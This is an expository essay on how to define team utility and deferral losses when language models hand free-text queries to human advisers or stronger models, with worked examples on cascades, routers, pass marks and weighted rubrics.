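# Defining team utility and deferral losses for free-text language model outputs

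## What deferral is and why free text makes it hard to score

Deferral means passing a query from a language model to a costlier answerer, either a person or a stronger model. Firms do it because a cheap model handles most questions well but some badly, and sending every question to the best answerer costs too much. The deferral rule, which picks the queries to pass on, needs a measure of how good each answer would be and what it would cost. That measure is easy to write down when the answer is a label, such as "spam" or "pneumonia", but hard when the answer is a paragraph of text.

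In August 2024 Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, let an agent built on a language model handle some standardised customer service chats, with a human worker supervising each one. A monitoring algorithm passed a chat to the worker when the request went beyond what the agent could do or when the customer showed frustration. Workers could also step in on their own. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on this randomised experiment, which covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. The agent took on 11,069 of those chats, and a person eventually took over in 65% of them.

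The 3,874 chats that the agent finished alone give mixed evidence on whether the system handed over the right chats. Wang and colleagues matched each one with a similar chat that a person had handled throughout. Customers came back with the same issue within seven days about equally often in both groups, which suggests that the agent had needed no help. But customers rated the agent's chats 0.858 points lower on a five-point scale, which suggests that quite a few of them would have preferred a person. Wang and colleagues think the gap probably reflects communication style rather than a failure to fix the problem. Alibaba has to decide whether style should count, and more data won't settle that. The ratings also cover only 17% of the chats in the experiment.

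The chats that did go to a person are no easier to judge. Where frustration had triggered the handover, ratings were 0.928 points lower than in matched chats that a person had handled from the start, and repeat contacts were 6 percentage points higher. But a deferral rule needs a comparison between the person taking over at that point and the agent carrying on. The agent might have done even worse, and we can't tell from the experiment.

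So it is right to hand over a query when the costlier answerer's answer would be better than the model's by enough to cover the extra cost. This comparison is based on *team utility*, which is the value of the answer finally delivered minus all model and human costs of producing it, including the adviser's time, the customer's wait and the model's running costs. A *deferral loss* is the quantity a builder minimises when training or tuning the rule, as a stand-in for negative team utility.

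### Cascades, routers and who answers next

In a cascade, a cheap model answers first and a rule then decides whether to defer. A router uses only the query to choose which model or person will answer. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) make the same distinction in their survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, and note that working products often combine the two. Taobao, for example, first used a classifier as a router, which sent over 90% of chats straight to a person because the issue was not standard enough for the agent. The monitoring algorithm then worked as a cascade on the remaining chats.

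A router avoids paying for the cheap model's answer when it sends a query to the stronger model, but as *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) points out, it cannot revise its choice after a poor answer. A cascade can, but it takes longer, and a customer in a live chat has to wait through the failed attempt. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a design between the two, in which the system can stop the cheap model halfway through an answer and call the stronger one.

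It matters a good deal whether the costlier answerer is a person or a model. A builder can pay to run a stronger model on a whole test set overnight and see what it would have written for every query, but doing the same with a support team would be unreasonably expensive. People also have limited hours, so each query sent to them may delay others. But a person may have information that the model lacks. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, explicitly allow for an expert who may see facts that privacy rules keep from the model.

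### The rule when answers are labels

The oldest version of the problem has no second answerer at all. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied a pattern recogniser that may refuse to answer. Say that a correct label costs nothing, a wrong label costs 1 and a refusal costs a fixed amount c. If the most probable label has probability p, then answering costs 1 − p on average and refusing costs c. The best policy is therefore to refuse when

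1 − p ≥ c, or equivalently p ≤ 1 − c.

With a refusal cost of c = 0.2, the system answers only when it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that the decision is the same whether the exact figure is above 0.88 or above 0.96. With two possible labels, c must be between 0 and ½. At 0 the system may as well refuse everything, and from ½ upwards a coin toss is no worse than refusing. In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri give the example of the cost of routing a caller from an automated phone system to a customer representative.

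Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, note that the deferral penalty c is hard to set when errors and refusals are measured in different units, such as injured patients and doctors' hours. One alternative is to cap the error rate on the answered queries and answer as many as possible. Another is to fix the share of queries answered and minimise the errors among them. Franc and colleagues prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which computes the expected loss of answering and refuses above a threshold. A manager who says "defer 20% of queries" has therefore implicitly set c.

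Chow's c is the same whatever happens after the refusal. In a support centre somebody then answers the question, and that person may be wrong too. Mozannar and Sontag put this into the loss. Let h(x) be the model's answer to query x, y the correct label, m the expert's answer, and r(x) the deferral rule, equal to 1 when the system defers and 0 when it doesn't. The system loss is

L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓᴱ(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1} ],

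where E is the average over queries, 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, ℓ is the cost of the model's answer and ℓᴱ the cost of using the expert. If ℓᴱ is a constant, this is Chow's problem again. The usual choice counts errors:

- when the model answers, the cost is 1 if h(x) ≠ y and 0 otherwise;
- when the system defers, the cost is 1 if m ≠ y and 0 otherwise, plus a query cost c(x).

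*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) still uses this form. In an experiment on labelled images, it adds a penalty of 0.05 to each expert's error and rescales the sum so that it never exceeds 1.

The best rule follows by comparing the two expected costs for each query. Answering costs 1 − P(h(x) = y | x). Deferring costs 1 − P(m = y | x) + c(x). So the system should defer when

P(m = y | x) − P(h(x) = y | x) > c(x).

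The rule is to defer when the expert's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than the cost of querying the expert. Mozannar and Sontag prove this rule for the case with no query cost. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove it for a constant cost, with a larger model as the expert.

The model's confidence alone is not enough to apply this rule. Suppose c = 0.1 and there are two queries. On the first, the model is right with probability 0.60 and the adviser with probability 0.65, so the gain from deferring is 0.05 and the model should keep the query. On the second, the model is right with probability 0.80 and the adviser with probability 0.98, so the gain is 0.18 and the model should defer. But a confidence threshold high enough to defer the second query would also defer the first. Jitkrittum and colleagues show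 that low confidence is misleading when the adviser is a specialist, good on some inputs and poor on others, or when some labels are noise that no answerer can predict. If the adviser is equally reliable on every query, confidence alone works well enough.

Under the system loss, the most accurate model need not make the best team, because the model's mistakes on deferred queries don't count. Suppose half of a shop's questions concern returns and half concern locked accounts. Model P gets 80% right in both halves. Model Q gets 95% of the returns questions right and 40% of the account questions. P is more accurate overall, at 80% against 67.5%. But if advisers take every account question and answer them all correctly, the team with P gets 10% of all questions wrong and the team with Q gets 2.5% wrong, for the same wage bill. Mozannar and Sontag give a similar example with a linear classifier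 and two groups of cases, where the expert is perfect on the larger group. A classifier trained alone has to fit both groups and probably separates neither. If the builder trains it jointly with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group while the expert handles the larger one.

### What free text breaks

Training on this loss requires the correct label y and the expert's answer m for each query, plus a way to check whether two answers are the same. Free text makes all three requirements harder to meet.

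A question such as how to return a pair of shoes has hundreds of good replies, nearly all worded differently, so the test h(x) ≠ y would mark nearly all of them as errors. The model's confidence is also harder to interpret. A classifier puts its probability on one label, but a language model spreads it over every wording of the same answer. The most likely wording can therefore have a tiny probability even when the model would give the same content every time, which makes a threshold of 0.8 useless.

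Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025) start from this difficulty in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*. In their cascade, several small models answer, and the system defers to a large model when the answers differ too much in meaning. This did well on translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. On trivia questions, at 40% of the large model's compute, the older signal based on word probabilities did better, scoring 0.776 against 0.750. Agreement is a clue about reliability but doesn't measure an answer's value, since several models can make the same mistake.

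Quality also comes in degrees. A reply that gives the correct deadline for returns but leaves out the return fee is neither fully right nor fully wrong. The general system loss can handle such replies because ℓ can be any loss function. The error-counting version and the rule stated in probabilities only work if someone first decides which replies count as right.

Free text also lacks the correct label y that comes with each example in a classification dataset. In a log of support chats, for instance, the closest thing to a label is what the customer did next. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) notes that routers that learn who should answer rely heavily on ground-truth correctness or reward signals for training. For free text, someone has to create those scores, and they will contain errors.

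Using the human's answer as the missing label means scoring every human reply as correct, even though human answers vary in quality too. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) criticize most work on deferral for treating the expert's reliability as fixed, although fatigue and cognitive biases shift it over time. The Taobao workers' replies were also uneven. When they took over a chat from the agent because the customer was frustrated, they sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 when the problem was technical, and they scored lower on proactivity. They also wrote a much smaller share of the whole chat, but that is weaker evidence because these handovers came late.

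Finally, most queries have no expert answer. An ordinary log contains the adviser's reply only where the old system deferred, and those queries are not a random sample. Moslem and Kelleher describe the same gap for routers that choose between models, where each past query has an answer only from the model that served it. They also report a method by Tsiourvas and colleagues that corrects statistically for how the old system made its choices. Alibaba partly got around the problem with a control group of workers who handled everything themselves, but this provides a similar chat with a similar customer rather than a human answer to the same query.

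### Assuming a right answer

Much recent work avoids these difficulties by assumption. RLCascadeRouter lists queries "with known answers" among the most common uses of routing. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025), whose cascade ends with a human expert, assumes that each response is correct or incorrect "with no ambiguity".

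*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) names customer support and healthcare as settings where firms pair language models with experts, and works out how a growing queue of deferred queries should change the deferral rule. However, it assumes that an answer either matches the ground truth or doesn't, and that the experts "always provide the correct answer". Its real-world tests use mathematics problems and medical exam questions, where these assumptions are close to true. If the language model's answer is sent, nobody learns whether it was right.

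Assuming that the expert is always right is a fair simplification for proving theorems about queues, but it leaves out half of the deferral problem, the expert's own chance of being wrong. The gain from deferring is then the model's chance of being wrong, and apart from the queue, the rule is again Chow's, which defers when confidence is low. At Taobao, this rule would escalate the chats where the agent was most likely to fail, whether or not a person could still rescue them.

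## Write down the team utility and derive the rule for deferring

The rule for deferring to a person needs four estimates for each query: the quality and cost of the model's answer, and the quality and cost of the person's. Knowing where the model fails would be enough only if people never made mistakes and their time were free. Once all four estimates are in the same unit, deriving the rule takes a few lines of algebra, and it works for a paragraph of text as well as for a label.

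### The utility of one answer

Suppose that having a perfect answer to a query instead of a worthless one is worth V dollars to a firm. How a firm might arrive at V is a separate problem, and here V is simply given. A quality score q, between 0 and 1, measures the answer that the customer actually gets. The team utility of the query is then

U = V · q − computing cost − cost of human time − cost of delay,

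with all three costs in dollars. The cost of delay is whatever the customer's wait costs the firm.

The formula makes an answer's worth proportional to its quality score, which is a strong requirement. If an answer scores 0.6, the firm should be indifferent between that answer and a gamble with a 60% chance of a perfect answer and a 40% chance of a worthless one. A grader who writes 0.6 for "fairly good" probably isn't making that comparison.

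Nobody knows in advance what an adviser will write, so the quality of a deferred query has to be an expected value. A builder can easily overestimate the advisers' quality by accident when calculating it. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) shows that, for numerical predictions and squared error, replacing the predictions of experts who disagree with their average biases the estimate of the team's loss, because errors on either side cancel out. The equivalent shortcut with text is to score one polished reference reply. If three advisers would write answers worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the expected quality is 0.7, regardless of how the reference scores.

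### The rule in four steps

Write q₁(x) for the expected quality of the model's answer to query x, and k₁(x) for everything it costs to deliver that answer. Write q₂(x) and k₂(x) for the same quantities when the system defers to the costlier answerer, whether a person or a stronger model. The two possible utilities are

U₁(x) = V · q₁(x) − k₁(x) if the model answers,

U₂(x) = V · q₂(x) − k₂(x) if the system defers.

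As before, r(x) is 1 when the system defers and 0 when it doesn't. The average utility over all queries is

E[(1 − r(x)) · U₁(x) + r(x) · U₂(x)] = E[U₁(x)] + E[r(x) · (U₂(x) − U₁(x))].

The first term on the right is what the firm would get if it never deferred, and no deferral rule can change it. The second term collects the difference U₂ − U₁ on the deferred queries only. It is largest when the system defers every query with a positive difference and no others. Call g(x) = q₂(x) − q₁(x) the gain from deferral. The system should then defer when

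V · g(x) > k₂(x) − k₁(x), or equivalently g(x) > (k₂(x) − k₁(x)) / V.

In words, defer when the value of the gain exceeds the extra cost.

A builder can derive the same rule using losses instead of utilities. *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) uses a system loss like Mozannar and Sontag's for models that predict numbers, where answers are also good or bad by degrees, and it allows any bounded loss. If the loss on an answer is V · (1 − q), adding the costs of producing the answer gives V − U, so minimizing this total maximizes utility.

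The rule for labels is the special case in which V is 1, every answer scores either 1 or 0, and deferral has a constant extra cost c. The expected quality of an answer is then its probability of being right, which gives the rule that Jitkrittum and colleagues prove for two classifiers.

### Five queries

In an invented example, a support centre receives five queries, A to E. A full-quality answer to each is worth $40, a human answer costs $8 including the customer's wait, and the model's running costs are negligible. The deferral threshold is therefore 8/40 = 0.20.

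| Query | Model quality | Human quality | Gain | Value of gain | Value minus $8 | Defer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | $2 | −$6 | No |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | $12 | +$4 | Yes |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | $4 | −$4 | No |
| D | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 | $4 | −$4 | No |
| E | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.40 | $16 | +$8 | Yes |

The human is better on every query, but only B and E are worth $8. The net results of five possible policies are:

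| Policy | Value delivered | Cost of human answers | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer nothing | $120 | $0 | $120 |
| Defer everything | $158 | $40 | $118 |
| Defer C and E, the two weakest model answers | $140 | $16 | $124 |
| Defer B, C and E, the three weakest | $152 | $24 | $128 |
| Defer B and E, the two largest gains | $148 | $16 | $132 |

Query C is the problem with ranking by model quality. It may be a complaint so vague that an adviser can do little with it either, but it has the weakest model answer, so any threshold on model quality that defers B or E also defers C. The best such threshold defers three queries and earns $128.

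A wrong decision costs the absolute difference between the value of the gain and the extra cost, |V · g(x) − (k₂(x) − k₁(x))|. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove the corresponding result for labels. Keeping E costs the firm $8, and deferring A costs it $6. Swapping B for C loses $4 twice, which accounts for the $8 difference between $132 and $124.

When gains are estimated from noisy scores, mistakes are most likely on queries near the threshold, where they cost little. If a sixth query had a gain of 0.19 and the system deferred it anyway, the firm would lose 40 cents. The system would get E wrong only if its estimate of E's gain were off by at least 0.20.

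### Why the hardest queries can be poor ones to defer

Query C is invented, but real models show the same pattern. The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, gives a language model of ability θ the probability σ(θ − d) of solving a query of difficulty d, where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The gain from handing a query from a model of ability θ₂ to one of higher ability θ₁ is then

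σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d).

With abilities of 2 and 0, the gain is 0.46 at difficulty 1, halfway between the two abilities. It falls to 0.04 at difficulty 5, because both models nearly always fail, and at difficulty −3, because both nearly always succeed.

Wang, White and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* and test it on 800 queries from 17 benchmarks. They escalated a fifth of the queries from a cheap model to an expensive one. Accuracy was 6.3 points (±3) higher when they escalated queries between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty than when they escalated the hardest fifth.

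Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, found the same hump on 200 mathematics and exam problems. Replacing two weaker models with GPT-5.4 raised accuracy by 33 points on the hardest problems, 46 on the next band and 31 on the one after that, but lowered it by 6 points on the easiest. However, the weaker models scored 0% on the hardest band and 100% on the easiest, so their results probably helped to define the bands, and the 6-point loss may be partly an artefact. Bao and colleagues also tried a rule that escalates only queries with moderate uncertainty. It beat the best alternative by 0.3 to 4.4 points on 280 test items per weak model, which is weak support for the rule even if the hump is real.

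Wang and colleagues dislike this result because they think a user with a very hard question would want the more capable model to try, and would ask it directly if they learned that a weaker one had answered. So they propose rewarding routers for escalating the hardest queries, even impossible ones, though they call this a judgment that readers may reject. They add that partial credit could make the difference measurable but is hard to assign.

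The objection concerns how attempts are scored. If a strong model's failed attempt is more useful than a weak model's, a score that measures usefulness makes q₂ higher than q₁ on that query, and the gain rule includes the difference. A score that only allows right and wrong gives both attempts zero, which omits the difference. If the strong model's attempt is no more useful, the firm has paid extra for nothing, regardless of what the user would have preferred.

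### Choosing by quality or by gain in translation

Gain is harder to estimate than quality because it depends on both answers, so it matters how much a builder loses by using the model's quality alone. Translation is a convenient task for measuring this loss because test sets come with human reference translations. In *RouteLMT*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired a 0.6-billion-parameter translation model with an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. Both models translated the same sentences from English into Chinese and Russian, and from each of those languages into English. The results were graded on a scale up to 100 by XCOMET-XXL, an automatic scorer that compares a translation with the reference. 30% of the sentences could be deferred to the large model.

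Luo and colleagues first assumed perfect knowledge of the scores. They compared selecting the sentences that the small model translated worst with selecting those that the large model improved most. The rank correlation between the two signals was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order, and the two selections shared 75% of their sentences. The average improvement in the selected sentences was 16.73 points when selecting by quality, 19.48 when selecting by gain, and 5.83 when selecting at random. Quality alone therefore achieved about 80% of the possible improvement over random selection.

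A live system has to predict. Luo and colleagues trained a small added layer that takes as input the small translator's internal state after it has processed the request but before it has translated anything. One version predicted the gain, and another predicted the small model's quality.

| How the 30% were chosen | Average improvement (points) |
|---|---|
| At random | 5.83 |
| Longest sentences | 9.35 |
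| Lowest predicted quality | 11.77 |
| Highest predicted gain | 12.13 |
| Lowest true quality | 16.73 |
| Highest true gain | 19.48 |

Predicting the gain beats predicting quality by only 0.36 points, whereas imperfect prediction loses more than 7. On colloquial text, predicting quality did slightly better, at 8.92 against 8.87. Moslem and Kelleher list RouteLMT among routers based on difficulty, and in these results routing by difficulty and routing by gain perform similarly. Two translation models from the same family probably struggle with many of the same sentences in similar ways. A person and a model have less in common, so the model's quality may be a worse guide to the gain from deferring to a person, though this experiment doesn't test that.

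Other tasks give gain a clearer advantage. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* compares several signals on three benchmarks, using heavy sampling to estimate the true probabilities. One signal was the weak model's true chance of being wrong. When the strong model could take at most 40% of queries, this did worse than a signal that used no correct answers at all:

P(the strong model's answer differs from the weak one's) − P(two answers from the strong model differ from each other).

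The formula includes the second term because a strong model whose answers contradict each other is less likely to offer a useful correction. The formula gives the exact gain if the strong model's spread of answers matches the true probabilities, and an approximation otherwise. Applying it to free text also requires a rule for when two answers count as different.

### A fixed share or a fixed price

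The rule so far applies a penalty to each deferral. Many firms instead cap the share of queries they defer, because a support centre has a set number of advisers on shift. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) set out an early version of this problem, in which a firm divides a limited amount of human effort among the cases it doesn't leave to the algorithm. The firm has to estimate the algorithm's and the human's errors on each case. The human's errors depend on how much effort the case gets, so q₂ is the quality an adviser achieves in a given amount of time.

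Okati and colleagues prove that if people can take at most a share b of the cases, the best policy again defers when the model's expected loss exceeds the human's by more than a threshold, which b determines. The threshold is never below zero, so the system may defer less than this share. It should keep any query on which the human is expected to do worse than the model, even when advisers are available.

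With a fixed share and equal costs, the builder only has to get the order of the gains right. If a grader avoids the ends of the scale, so that every gain comes out at 60% of its true size, B's gain becomes 0.18 and E's becomes 0.24. A centre that defers two queries in five still picks B and E. With a fixed price, the builder also has to get the units of quality right. Using the same grader's scores, a centre that defers whenever the gain exceeds 0.20 doesn't defer B and loses $4.

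But ranking the answers correctly isn't enough. Squaring every score in the example keeps the ranking the same but changes the gains for C and D, which were both 0.10, to 0.07 and 0.16.

As with labels, fixing the share of queries to defer implies a price for a human answer. Deferring two queries in five is right if a human answer costs between $4 and $12. A manager who allows only one deferral defers E and gets a total of $128. Requiring three adds C or D and also gives $128, because the third deferral costs $8 and brings in $4. If the third adviser is already on shift and would otherwise be idle, the extra cost is lower than $8 and deferring three may be right.

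When costs differ between queries, the order of the gains no longer settles anything. Say that E needs a long investigation and costs $20, while D takes a moment and costs $3. E's gain of $16 no longer covers its cost, but D's gain of $4 does, so the system should now defer B and D. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, prove the general rule for a router with a limit on average spending. For each query it picks the answerer with the highest value of

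quality − λ · cost,

where λ is the quality that each extra dollar must buy. If the firm knows V, then λ is 1/V, or 0.025 per dollar in the example. If it only knows its budget, it raises λ until spending fits. Ties may need a random choice to land exactly on the budget, as they would between C and D at the original prices.

This rule favours queries that are cheap to escalate, and Wang and colleagues also object to this. In their data, escalating the 20% of queries with the shortest expected answers gave accuracy within 1.6 points of escalating the hardest 20%, at 1.5% of the cost. They call this accuracy hacking and suggest charging every answer at its model's average cost. But if long answers do cost more, a firm paying for them should want to know. The rule's weak point is its assumption that all correct answers are worth the same. If questions with long answers matter more to customers,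 V should be higher for them, and the rule will then escalate more of them with costs unchanged.

### When the first answer is already paid for

The extra cost k₂ − k₁ depends on when the system decides. In a router, k₂ covers only the second answer. In a cascade, k₂ covers both answers, so the model's cost cancels and the extra cost is the full cost of the second answer.

Dekoninck and colleagues give an example with two models. The first has answered at a cost of 1, and its answer has an estimated quality of 0.3. The second would cost 2 and has an expected quality of 0.6. Stopping is worth 0.3 − λ and continuing is worth 0.6 − 3λ, so the cascade should continue only if λ is below 0.15. A router with the same estimates would compare 0.3 − λ with 0.6 − 2λ and choose the second model for any λ below 0.3.

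With human advisers, the difference is usually small. If each model answer cost 50 cents in the five-query example, the threshold would stay at 0.20 for a cascade and fall to 0.1875 for a router. Both would still defer B and E. The cascade would run the model on all five queries and net $129.50, while the router would run it on only three and net $130.50.

For its extra dollar, the cascade sees the model's answer before deciding. If the router can't tell from the question alone that the model will do badly on B, and leaves B to the model, its total falls to $126, less than the cascade earns. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that a cascade is worthwhile only if seeing the answer gives a much better estimate of quality than the query does.

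Luo and colleagues report a large benefit from checking the small model's translation before deciding whether to defer. When they relied on their gain predictor alone, about 8% of the sentences sent to the large model scored at least 5 points worse than the small model's version. In one, the small model left "WA" as it was in a headline about jails, and the large model wrongly expanded it to Western Australia. When they also scored the small model's translation before deciding, these severe losses fell to 5.7% and the average improvement rose from 12.13 to 16.73 points. Choosing by true quality gives exactly the same 16.73-point improvement, so the check may have used the human reference, which a live system wouldn't have.

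The first answer still gives little information about the second. The usual cascade defers when the first answer scores below a fixed threshold. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that, apart from some technical conditions, this rule is optimal only if the later models' quality and all the costs are the same for every query. Human quality ranges from 0.40 to 0.95 in the five-query example, which is why the threshold on model quality fell $4 short.

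Routers have the harder estimation problem, and commercial ones don't seem to have solved it. Wang and colleagues tested six of them in 14 settings against a random mix of two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5, at the same average cost. None was more accurate than the random mix, and one was 10.5 points worse. Their own router, built to send harder queries to the stronger model, also did no better than chance on accuracy. Routing between these two models could gain little, since Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and 96% cheaper. When the gains are that small, picking a good pair of models matters far more than deciding which one answers each query.

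## Decide what counts as a good answer: pass or fail, partial credit, or a rubric

In the five-query example, the model's answer to B has a quality of 0.60 and the adviser's has 0.90. Before anyone can assign these scores, somebody has to decide what they measure. A builder can compare an answer with a reference, mark it pass or fail, give it partial credit, score it against a weighted rubric, or count its correct claims. Two graders who agree completely about what is right and wrong with an answer can still defer different queries because they use different scales.

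### Matching a reference answer

The simplest scale needs one stored answer per query:

q = 1 if the answer means the same as the reference, and 0 otherwise.

It also needs a way to check whether two answers are equivalent, which is hard to build even for short formulas. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check six physics benchmarks. One question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer of √6P/18, but the automatic scorer gave it zero. On the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises, the physicists reviewed 152 cases in which the scorer had rejected every attempt by Sol. They attributed four to the model's mistakes and the rest to faulty scoring, questions or reference answers.

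Errors like these can create an apparent gain from deferral or hide a real one. On a sample from PHYBench, one of the benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5% and Sol 26.5% before the corrections. Both scored about 90% afterward, which removed the apparent reason to pass Sol's queries to Gemini. On CritPt, a set of research-level questions, Sol's lead over Gemini grew from 15 points to 33 after the corrections. The corrected scores cover somewhat fewer questions, but that probably explains little of such large shifts.

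The reference answer may be wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists and asked for numbers instead of formulas so that answers would be easy to check. Two questions still left a convention open, so the grading key had to allow for more than one choice. The team also marked several answers by GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, as wrong at first. After consulting the physicists who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in some of the physicists' solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every such case. Its final score was 49 out of 50. A deferral rule trained on the original key would have learned to send those questions to experts whose solutions were wrong.

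Checking every reference takes a lot of work, so benchmark builders look for easy ways to spot the ones likely to be wrong. *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems, describes a screen that flags a reference when two models from the Qwen family agree on a different answer. Independent derivations of 157 flagged answers confirmed only six errors. When two models from one family agree against the reference, they have usually made the same mistake. Repeated failure by a much stronger model seems a better sign of a faulty item. On UGPhysics, one of the benchmarks in the audit by Ansari and colleagues, 18 of the 22 cases that Sol kept failing had a defective question or reference.

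Both kinds of check start from apparent failures, so they miss cases where the model matched a wrong reference. For deferral, the builder should recheck some passes as well as failures, for both the model and the human. If only the model's failures are rechecked, its quality score rises while the human's stays the same, and the system will defer to the human too rarely.

### Pass or fail

When many different answers would do, a grader can ask whether each one meets a standard. If s is the grader's underlying score and τ is the pass mark, then

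q = 1 if s ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

Pass-or-fail scoring is the true utility when an answer below the standard is unusable. A tax return with the wrong total is sent back, however neat the rest is. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, which gives AI agents 100 tasks in electronic health records and counts a run as successful only if it passes both the automatic checks and a rubric-based assessment. A partly correct prescription may be worse than none.

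The pass mark determines which queries are worth deferring. Suppose each score in the five-query example is the quality of the one answer the model or adviser would write, and a pass is worth the full $40. Deferring then pays only on queries where the adviser passes and the model fails.

| Pass mark | Queries deferred |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | C |
| 0.50 | E |
| 0.70 | B and E |
| 0.80 | B, D and E |
| 0.88 | B |
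| 0.93 | A |

Raising the pass mark from 0.7 to 0.8 changes only the decision for D, because the model's score of 0.75 passes at 0.7 but fails at 0.8. Every query goes to a human at some pass mark. A higher pass mark doesn't always send more queries to humans, because at 0.93 the advisers also fail on every query except A.

If the graded scores are correct, using a pass mark of 0.8 earns $128 instead of $132, because deferring D costs $8 and adds only $4 of value. But if customers can't use anything below 0.8, deferring B, D and E earns $136, while the graded rule, which keeps D, earns $104. In this example, giving partial credit to useless answers loses $32, eight times the $4 lost by the opposite mistake.

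A builder also has to apply the pass mark to each answer before averaging the pass/fail results. With a pass mark of 0.8, an adviser whose answers score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 passes two times in three, while an adviser whose answers always score 0.7 never passes, even though both average 0.7.

The natural place to get a pass mark is from whoever uses the answers. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, took theirs from professional practice. Each case in their Chinese medical benchmark has 30 yes-or-no criteria. Physicians wrote answers to 285 cases, a separate group of physicians marked them, and the answers met 10.19 criteria on average. Zheng and colleagues therefore set the mark at 10, and they give credit by degrees above it. If an answer meets s criteria, then

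q = max(0, s − 9) / 21.

If an adviser improves an answer from 2 criteria to 9, the gain is 0.23 on the plain share, s/30, and zero on the ClinConsensus scale. Going from 20 to 25 gains 0.17 on the plain share and 0.24 on the ClinConsensus scale. With a deferral threshold of 0.20, the team would therefore defer only the first query under the plain share and only the second under the ClinConsensus scale. Zheng and colleagues rightly warn that their mark is not a clinical safety threshold. The median physician answer met nine criteria, so at least half of the physicians' answers would earn no credit.

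### Partial credit

Partial credit is the true utility when each correct item helps by itself. A customer who asks three unrelated questions and gets two good answers has received roughly two thirds of the help. If item i is worth vᵢ to the customer, then

q = (sum of vᵢ over the correct items) / (sum of vᵢ over all items).

Graders more often score a whole answer on a few levels. *Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading* (Šindelář, Prášil and colleagues, 2026) describes how graders in PISA, the international test for teenagers, give an answer 2 for full credit, 1 for partial credit or 0. They work from a written description of each level for each question.

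The descriptions help graders agree on the level, but they don't determine how much each level is worth. Dividing the marks by two gives 0, 0.5 and 1, which assumes that a partly right answer is worth half as much as a right one. In the support centre, this makes turning a worthless answer into a partly right one worth $20. If a partly right answer gives customers only a fifth of the value of a right one, the same improvement is worth $8, which just covers the cost of the adviser. Making a partly right answer fully right is then worth $32 instead of $20. A lower value for partly right answers therefore shifts human time from worthless answers to partly right ones.

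Partial credit is misleading when the items depend on each other. If nine of the ten steps in instructions for reconnecting a router were correct, the answer would score 0.9, but the customer would still be offline.

### Weighted rubrics and HealthBench

Most long answers contain some parts that help independently, some that are essential and some that could do harm. A weighted rubric tries to capture all of this with a list of criteria for one query. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, pairs health conversations with rubrics by physicians. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion has a positive or negative point value and a grader marks it as met or not met. The score is

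q = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points).

Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, reproduce one complete rubric. A woman in labour at a small rural health post, with no surgery unit, asks what to do if there are complications. A reply can earn 75 points:

- 46 for telling her about urgent transfer, arranging transport with the staff, contacting emergency services, warning signs and the importance of time;
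- 29 for listing common complications and what to do about three of them.

Five further criteria each cost 10 points. One applies if the reply suggests grasping the baby's head and pulling hard.

Suppose an adviser writes a short reply that earns only the first 46 points, for a score of 46/75, or 0.61. The model writes a long reply that earns all 75 points but loses 10 for also suggesting pulling on the head, so it scores 65/75, or 0.87. The gain from deferral is −0.25, so the system sends the model's dangerous reply. The penalty would have to exceed 29 points for the adviser's reply to score higher.

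Some criteria shouldn't be open to this kind of trade. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, combines a weighted score with "blockers", criteria that an answer must meet whatever else it does. The equivalent here is

q = weighted score × b₁ × b₂ × …,

where each b is 1 if the answer meets that essential criterion and 0 if it doesn't. With a blocker against the dangerous advice, the model's reply scores 0 and the gain is 0.61. *FrontierPhysics* also scores papers and reports that the task contributors supplied as references, and one of them got 100% on the weighted criteria but failed because it met only two of the three blockers. Another contributor's original paper scored just 50% on the weighted criteria. That may say more about the rubric than the physics, since nobody wrote the paper to satisfy it.

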